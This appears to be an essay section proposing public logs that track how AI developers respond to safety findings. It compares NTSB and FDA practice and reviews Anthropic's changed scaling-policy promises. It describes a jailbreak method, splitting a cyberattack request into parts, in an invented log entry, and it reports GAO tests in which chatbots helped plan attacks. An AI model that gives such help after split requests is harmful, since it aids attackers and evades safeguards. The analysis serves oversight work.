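The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate a crash and recommend changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. AI assessors are usually in the same position. But the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation he receives from the NTSB. He must say whether his department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable or his reasons for refusing.

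The board publishes its recommendations and grades the replies, with labels such as "Open—Unacceptable Response". By its own count, recipients have acted acceptably on roughly four in five of its recommendations. This figure is not directly comparable with the Belfer Center's 14%. The board has spent decades following up its recommendations and judges the responses itself, whereas Casper and colleagues could count only what companies chose to publish. But the board can calculate a rate because it knows what it asked for and what each recipient replied.

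Publishing a bad grade does not force anyone to act. After a 1969 train collision in Connecticut, the NTSB called for systems that stop a train automatically when its driver makes a mistake. The board's records kept the recommendation from being forgotten, but it took a law to get it carried out. Congress did not pass that law until 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing the systems in December 2020.

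The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power. When its inspectors see possible violations at a drug factory, they give the managers a list of observations, called a Form 483, at the end of the visit. The company has no legal duty to answer, but if it replies within 15 business days, the agency will generally consider the reply before deciding whether to send a warning letter, which can lead to a seizure or a court case. The warning letter normally asks for another reply within 15 business days.

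The FDA posts warning letters online and marks those it has closed, so anyone can calculate the share still open. It closes a letter only after verifying for itself that the company has corrected the violations. A letter may stay open because the violations remain or because no inspector has returned to check. The public list has some of the same ambiguity as the Belfer Center's figures, but readers know which factories to ask about.

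AI developers could copy the deadlines without waiting for a law. Ninety days is too long to wait for a reply about a serious flaw in a model, and a developer can reproduce most findings and decide what to do within fifteen working days, even if the repair takes longer.

### A public log

A developer should publish a log with an entry for every significant finding. The table shows two invented entries. The entry for the accepted finding continues the case of Dr Shah, who found that users could get help with a cyberattack by splitting up the request.

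| Field | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Users can get help breaking into a network by splitting the request; our slowest alert took 31 hours | The model explains known software flaws to anyone, and should do so only for verified security staff |
| Source | Dr Shah, security researcher | Northgate Testing, outside assessor |
| Date received | 3 March | 14 April |
| Owner | Maria Lindqvist, head of safeguards | Daniel Osei, head of cyber policy |
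| Decision | Accepted, 6 March | Declined, 28 April |
| Reason | We reproduced it: the model helped with seven of 20 split requests | Public databases contain the same explanations, and small firms use the model to fix their software |
| Deadline | 20 March, to cut the delay to two hours or switch off the model's cyber functions | Review by 28 October, or within five days if the model explains a flaw that no public source covers |
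| Outside verification | On 19 March a tester tried 40 new split requests. The model helped with 11, and monitoring flagged all 11 within 95 minutes | A second assessor compared 50 answers with public sources and found 48 of them there. The other two are now entry 32 |
| Status | Closed by the tester; retest with the next model | Declined; Northgate disagrees, and its reply is attached |

The declined entry has a deadline because the facts behind a refusal can change. It also includes a discovery that would reopen the question, which makes it more useful than the bare explanation required under "comply or explain". Northgate can look for that kind of flaw instead of repeating its argument.

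The developer should not be able to close its own entries. In Dr Shah's case, the tester who repeated the attack closed the entry, much as the NTSB grades the replies to its own recommendations. If a source and a developer can't agree, both views should be published in the log.

*EvalCards* (2025) proposes standard reports on AI tests. Developers would provide a form for challenging their claims, name the team that will respond, and publish their criteria and timelines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) would set a deadline for correcting each problem and make a specific part of the company responsible for it. Staff could appeal a finding, and the consequences of failing would increase with the severity of the risk and the unit's other recent failures.

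Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to be formally accountable for the developer's response. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. The assessors' quarterly reports would list the recommendations it has not yet addressed. Readers could then compare the two lists, and if a recommendation were on the assessors' but missing from the developer's, someone would have to explain why.

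A developer with hundreds of millions of users could not write an entry for every complaint. It can use the filter US agencies apply to public comments, and log a criticism if accepting it would require a change. It can group repeated complaints and publish totals for the rest. For a dangerous flaw it has not yet fixed, the developer can publish the entry's number, date, owner and deadline, and add the details later.

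The log should also include a few summary figures, but these can mislead. A developer that accepts 30 findings and says it has fixed 24 could advertise that it has fixed 80% of them, even if outsiders have confirmed fixes for only 12 (40%). A developer could also improve its rate by logging many trivial findings and closing them quickly, so the source or an outside assessor should rate each finding's severity.

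The length of a log is a poor measure of a company's safety, because a developer that invites five assessors will probably have more entries than one that invites none. If journalists compare companies by the number of flaws they admit, the log will discourage developers from looking for flaws. A fairer comparison would be the age of each company's oldest serious entry that is still open.

### Changed promises at Anthropic

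A developer's promises belong in the log too, because critics rely on them when they judge a release. When the developer changes a promise, it should add an entry that gives the old promise, the new one, the reason for the change and what the change weakens.

Anthropic already keeps a public page of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and each recent version of the policy ends with a changelog. The table rearranges four of these changes as log entries. "ASL" stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. Higher-numbered levels are for more dangerous models.

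| Earlier promise | Change | Anthropic's reason | What became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully test models for dangerous capabilities every three months | October 2024: every six months | The shorter interval had led to rushed tests | A new capability could go unnoticed for longer |
| Define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it developed ASL-3 models | 31 March 2025: dropped | Dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels | Outsiders had less chance to check in advance what would trigger stricter safeguards |
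| Under ASL-3, protect models from theft by all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a state | 14 May 2025: excluded all sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and attackers were more likely to get round its safeguards | Skilled employees were no longer covered |
| Pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | 24 February 2026: replaced by promises to delay in two situations | A company that paused alone would let less careful developers set the pace | Anthropic no longer promises to wait if a less careful rival is close behind |

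In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Critics cited the 2023 promise and accused Anthropic of releasing the model without meeting its own requirement.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed what the levels meant. It later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. It also rejected the suggestion that it could change the policy whenever it liked, because changes need its board's approval.

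These replies answer part of the criticism. The release of Opus 4 appears to have complied with the policy in force at the time, and Anthropic had applied ASL-3 as a precaution without deciding that the model needed it. But the 2023 promise covered both a description of ASL-4 capabilities and the tests that would give warning of them, and Anthropic had not published such tests.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the company gave up this promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the launch. On its public page, Anthropic described that day's changes as "minor updates". It mentioned a new commitment to reconsider the capability thresholds whenever safeguards went up a level, but not the promise that this commitment replaced. Someone who relied on that summary would have thought Anthropic had only added to its obligations.

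### Dropping the pledge to pause

The February 2026 change was much larger. Under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, under which the system "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

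Version 3.0 contains narrower promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Anthropic makes no promise about what it will do if a careless competitor is about to catch up.

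Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The announcement cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

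*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that it had been easy to think the policy was a binding promise.

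It is fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew its pledge than that it broke it, because the company published its new policy with reasons and said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went ahead. Withdrawing a promise that the company no longer expects to keep is more honest than leaving it in place. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing, and Anthropic removed that part of the pledge and kept the part that would be easiest to keep.

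Anthropic could also have been plainer about the change. Its announcement explains the reasoning at length without using the word "pause". The changelog describes version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Anthropic's page has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A short table of old promises and their replacements would have been more useful than a line-by-line comparison, which would be hard to read for a complete rewrite.

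In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Its policy now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This may well be sincere, but critics can't hold a company to a promise to consider something.

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect. A developer that plans to weaken a promise should give at least 30 days' notice, so critics can object while the old promise still applies. In an emergency, it could change the promise immediately and publish the reason the same day.

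### Signs that the tracking has failed

A log can look complete and still be useless, often because nobody outside the company has checked the fixes it records. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After less than 12 hours of testing per platform, its investigators had got each chatbot to supply information that could help someone plan an attack. The GAO released the results on 18 November 2026.

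All four developers sent written replies, and the GAO responded to some of their points. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO agreed with Anthropic that its tests included too few trials for statistical significance. The developers also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests. OpenAI gave the most specific evidence, having rerun the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them and offered safer alternatives.

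IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI carried out this check itself and that the GAO did not verify it in its report. Other outsiders can't easily repeat the check because the GAO withheld its prompts to avoid helping attackers. The GAO also did not say which chatbot produced which results. It could solve this by running its old prompts on the new models and publishing only how many still worked. Until then, a log should describe these problems as "fixed, according to the developer".

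A missed deadline can also go unnoticed, especially if the developer replaces the old date with a new one, so the log should keep both. In 2024, Anthropic finished a set of tests three days late and then doubled the interval between tests. It disclosed the delay and the new interval together and gave a plausible reason, so readers could judge the change. Someone who saw only the new policy would not have known that Anthropic had missed the old deadline. Promises without dates are worse because nobody can show that they are late. If OpenAI had logged Sam Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" with a date, critics could have marked it overdue.

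Failures are hardest to spot when a company edits a promise without telling anyone. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that, according to an outside review, leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. Developers should keep every old version of their policies online, and critics should save dated copies in case developers don't.

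Anthropic has promised to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its policy's main procedures. The reviewer will not judge whether the company's decisions were good, but could still catch a misleading changelog by comparing each entry with the policy before and after the change.
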